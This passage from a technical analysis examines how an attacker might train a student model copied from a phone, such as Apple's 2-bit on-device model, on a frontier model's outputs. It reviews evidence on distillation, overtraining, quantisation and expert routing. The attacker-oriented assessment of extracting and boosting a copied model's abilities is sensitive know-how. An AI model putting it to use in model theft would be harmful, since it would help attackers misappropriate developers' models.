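| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model beat the slightly larger Llama model by 5 points on AIME, tied with it in science and trailed it by 2 points in programming. This pattern may be because DeepSeek started the two smallest Qwen students from versions specialised for mathematics. Moving from 1.5 to 7 billion weights within the Qwen family added 27 points on AIME and 21 in programming. With this much teacher data, size mattered far more than the choice between two good open families. An attacker choosing between a shipped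 student and an open model of equal size might find a similarly small difference.

Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, learned a great deal. It scored 28.9 on AIME, while GPT-4o scored 9.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0. This seems to conflict with the finding that small models do poorly with long reasoning, but DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues did, and started from a base model that could already do some mathematics. DeepSeek also didn't try shorter solutions, which might have worked even better.

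A small student probably depends on its teacher more than a large one does. DeepSeek tried training models by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0 on AIME this way, against 72.6 for the distilled version. Two smaller models, one of 7 billion weights and a sparse one of 16 billion, showed no meaningful improvement and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek later got a 7-billion-weight mathematics model to 22.3, so small models can learn without a teacher. But an attacker with a small model would gain more from buying a teacher's answers.

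The starting model matters much more when teacher examples are scarce. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Qwen models on the same 817 worked solutions. Both had 32 billion weights and the same architecture, but Alibaba had pretrained the newer one, Qwen2.5, on better data, especially in mathematics and code. Qwen2.5 is also the base model for s1.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
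|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B, after training | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after training | 57.1 | 94.8 |

After training, the older model still scored lower than the newer one had before training. The newer model also gained more from the same examples. It scored 16.5 on AIME before training, so its lead was at most 16.5 points, and that lead grew to 47.1 points afterwards. At least 30 points of the final gap therefore came from this larger gain.

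The newer base's knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Some of the candidate solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B and models derived from it, so the training text may have suited the newer base for other reasons. Both tests were also public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its training data may have included some of the problems. But neither explanation seems enough to account for a difference this large.

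Ye and colleagues conclude that a few good examples can bring out reasoning only where pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. This makes a starting model's pretraining more important than its resemblance to the teacher. A shipped student could help an attacker with 1,000 teacher examples a great deal if it had richer pretraining in mathematics or code than any free model of its size. By the same reasoning, it would be a much worse starting point if its pretraining were poorer. Alibaba released the two 32-billion-weight models only about five months apart in 2024, so a copied student could soon lose any advantage as open developers improve their pretraining.

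### Overtraining and the missing checkpoints

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from several points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each in the same way to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as it saw more text. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one with half its pretraining.

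To find out why, they added random noise to the weights of small models that they had pretrained for different lengths of time. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and beyond a certain point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of longer pretraining. Smaller training steps reduce the damage but may leave the model unable to learn the new task well.

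OLMo-1B showed the effect beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed none at 3 trillion, or about 430 per weight. If this ratio is what matters, which Springer and colleagues did not establish, a model of 4 billion weights would show the effect at around 10 trillion tokens. Developers train small models for unusually long because a phone can't run a larger one, so a shipped student could well be past that threshold. Small open models could be too. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight.

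*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the way pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards the end of a run, and the study found that this makes models more fragile. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, the damage from later fine-tuning rose suddenly when its developer began lowering the rate. The study also found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of a model's abilities, even when the model fitted the new examples equally well.

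Lowering the learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the fragility. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained themselves, the rate fell to zero in every run, yet longer runs produced more fragile models. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this step is partly correlational. They worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion weights, which is a drawback for a general theory but close to the range that matters for phones.

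Their result suggests that lacking an earlier checkpoint could matter to an attacker. The developers of OLMo and SmolLM3 publish checkpoints from partway through pretraining, so someone adapting those models can start from one that is less fragile. A device holds only the finished model, after the learning rate has fallen and the developer has fine-tuned it. Apple says its post-training combined fine-tuning on examples with several stages of reinforcement learning. An attacker's training could erase some of what the model learned in post-training without restoring its earlier flexibility.

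Lacking a base checkpoint may do little harm to an attacker who wants to teach a student to reason. Li and colleagues found that small base models had a larger gap than small instruction-tuned ones, so a finished model may be the better starting point for teaching long solutions. *LIMO* also started from an instruction-tuned model, the 32-billion-weight Qwen. Lacking a base checkpoint is a greater disadvantage for someone who wants to keep a student's broad abilities through a long training run.

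Changing the fine-tuning can also reduce the damage from overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less damage when researchers moved gradually from the pretraining task to the new one, or kept mixing in pretraining examples. Both methods use the pretraining data, which Apple, Google and most developers of open-weight models don't publish, though OLMo's developer does. Similar web text might work nearly as well.

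### Two bits per weight

Quantisation separates a copied student from an open model more clearly, because open developers usually publish the full-precision weights. Simon measured the file that holds the 20 billion weights of Apple's larger on-device model at 4.95 gigabytes. A byte is 8 bits, so the average is

$$\frac{4.95 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{20 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.98 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

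At 16 bits each, the same weights would take 40 gigabytes. Apple may store some weights with more bits than others, but most can have only about 2.

In the simplest scheme, two bits can distinguish four values. Suppose a group of weights can take the values −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Original weights of 0.004 and −0.003 both become 0. If fine-tuning then raises a weight from 0 to 0.0005, it is rounded back to 0 and the change is lost. Fine-tuning mostly makes very small changes, so a model that can only hold four values per group can barely learn.

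Developers get around this while they still have the original. In quantisation-aware training, which Apple used, the model computes its answers with rounded weights, but the training program applies its small changes to a high-precision copy. *pQuant* (2026) calls these copies shadow weights. The developer keeps them and puts only the rounded result on the device. Storing the rounded numbers in a more precise format lets later training make small changes, but it can't recover the original values, such as whether a zero was once 0.004 or −0.003.

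The loss depends heavily on the number of bits per weight. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current methods lose almost nothing at 4 bits, the precision Google used for the first Gemini Nano. At 2 bits, models compressed by rounding each weight separately after training did about as well as guessing. The table gives average scores on seven question-answering tests for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

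| Version of Phi-4-mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 71.0 |
| 2 bits, rounding each weight separately | about 29 |
| 2 bits, storing weights in groups | 61.8 |
| 2 bits, in groups, with recovery training | 63.8 |

Storing weights in groups works better because each group points to an entry in a shared list of common patterns fitted to the model's actual weights. Recovery training then adjusts those entries.

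These averages make 2-bit models look more useful to an attacker than they are. On tests that require the model to write out a solution or a program, the 2-bit Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its original score, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model kept 62%. An attacker who wants coding or mathematical ability would be starting with the abilities that compression had damaged most.

But the damage varied greatly between models. A sparse Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion weights at a time, kept essentially all of its score on the same tests. Apple's larger model is closer in design to that Qwen model than to Phi-4-mini, and Apple compressed it during training, which usually works better than rounding the weights afterwards. The 2-bit format alone is therefore weak evidence that Apple's model has lost much.

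### How much of the loss can training recover?

Sukthanker and colleagues used recovery training that teaches the 2-bit model to match the probabilities of its own full-precision original. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) uses the same target to train a small add-on that makes up for the rounding. Someone with only a device's copy doesn't have the original, and a frontier API is a poor substitute because it returns mostly text rather than probabilities and serves a different model.

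The results on teaching new tasks to a quantised model are more encouraging for an attacker. A common approach freezes the low-bit weights and trains a small add-on at higher precision. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such methods. One of them, ApiQ, fine-tuned 3-bit models about as well as 16-bit ones and came close at 2 bits on some tasks. A later method recovered roughly 8% to 11% of the accuracy that ApiQ's 2-bit models had lost. However, ApiQ does the quantising as well as preparing the add-on to offset the error, so it too starts from the full-precision weights.

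The sample text a developer chooses for compression also affects which tasks the compressed model does well. Most quantisation methods run some text through the model to decide which errors matter most. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compared generic text with text chosen to include tasks that suffer badly from compression. At 2 bits, the chosen text raised average accuracy by 1.83 points across six models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights, mostly on the kinds of task it included. A developer that tuned its compression for summaries and dictation could therefore have left the model worse at programming.

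About 90% of that gain remained when the researchers marked wrong answers as correct in the sample text, so the model was evidently not learning answers from it. The text seems to have helped the method preserve abilities the model already had, which again requires access to the original weights.

No one appears to have published a test of whether an attacker can train a 2-bit model on a frontier model's text without the 2-bit model's full-precision original. The closest results suggest that a 4-bit student would learn about as well as an uncompressed one, and that a 2-bit student would often learn less well, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. An attacker could avoid this problem by training an open model of the same size instead.

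### Experts chosen for each prompt

Apple's larger model loads only some of its groups of weights, called experts, for each request. A single pass through a training example can therefore adjust at most about a fifth of its 20 billion weights.

Other sparse models share this problem, but they choose experts for every token, so a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 chances to reach different experts. Simon's measurements suggest that Apple's model chooses only about every 32 tokens, or about 31 times in an answer of that length. An attacker would therefore need more examples, or more varied ones, to train all the experts evenly. Apple reduces the problem by keeping a large share of the active weights the same for every request.

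The choice of experts is also hard to correct. Training can adjust the experts the model used, but an expert it didn't use produces no output to learn from. If Apple trained the selection mainly on dictation, summaries and similar requests, the model may send programming problems to experts that are poorly suited to them. An attacker could retrain the selection as well, but without Apple's training software or the data originally used to specialise the experts.

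These difficulties also make the model's total size misleading. Its 20 billion weights help it store knowledge for many kinds of request, but it uses only as much computation per token as a model with 1 to 4 billion. Li and colleagues tested only dense models, so it is unclear whether a sparse model like this one would learn from long reasoning like a dense model with 20 billion weights or like one with 4 billion.

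Apple used to let outside developers train small adapters for its on-device model, but Simon reports that it dropped this in the 2026 operating systems while keeping adapters for its own features. He suspects this is because an adapter trained for one year's model would break when Apple replaced it with the next. Anyone who had trained a copied student would likewise need to repeat the training to benefit from Apple's improvements.
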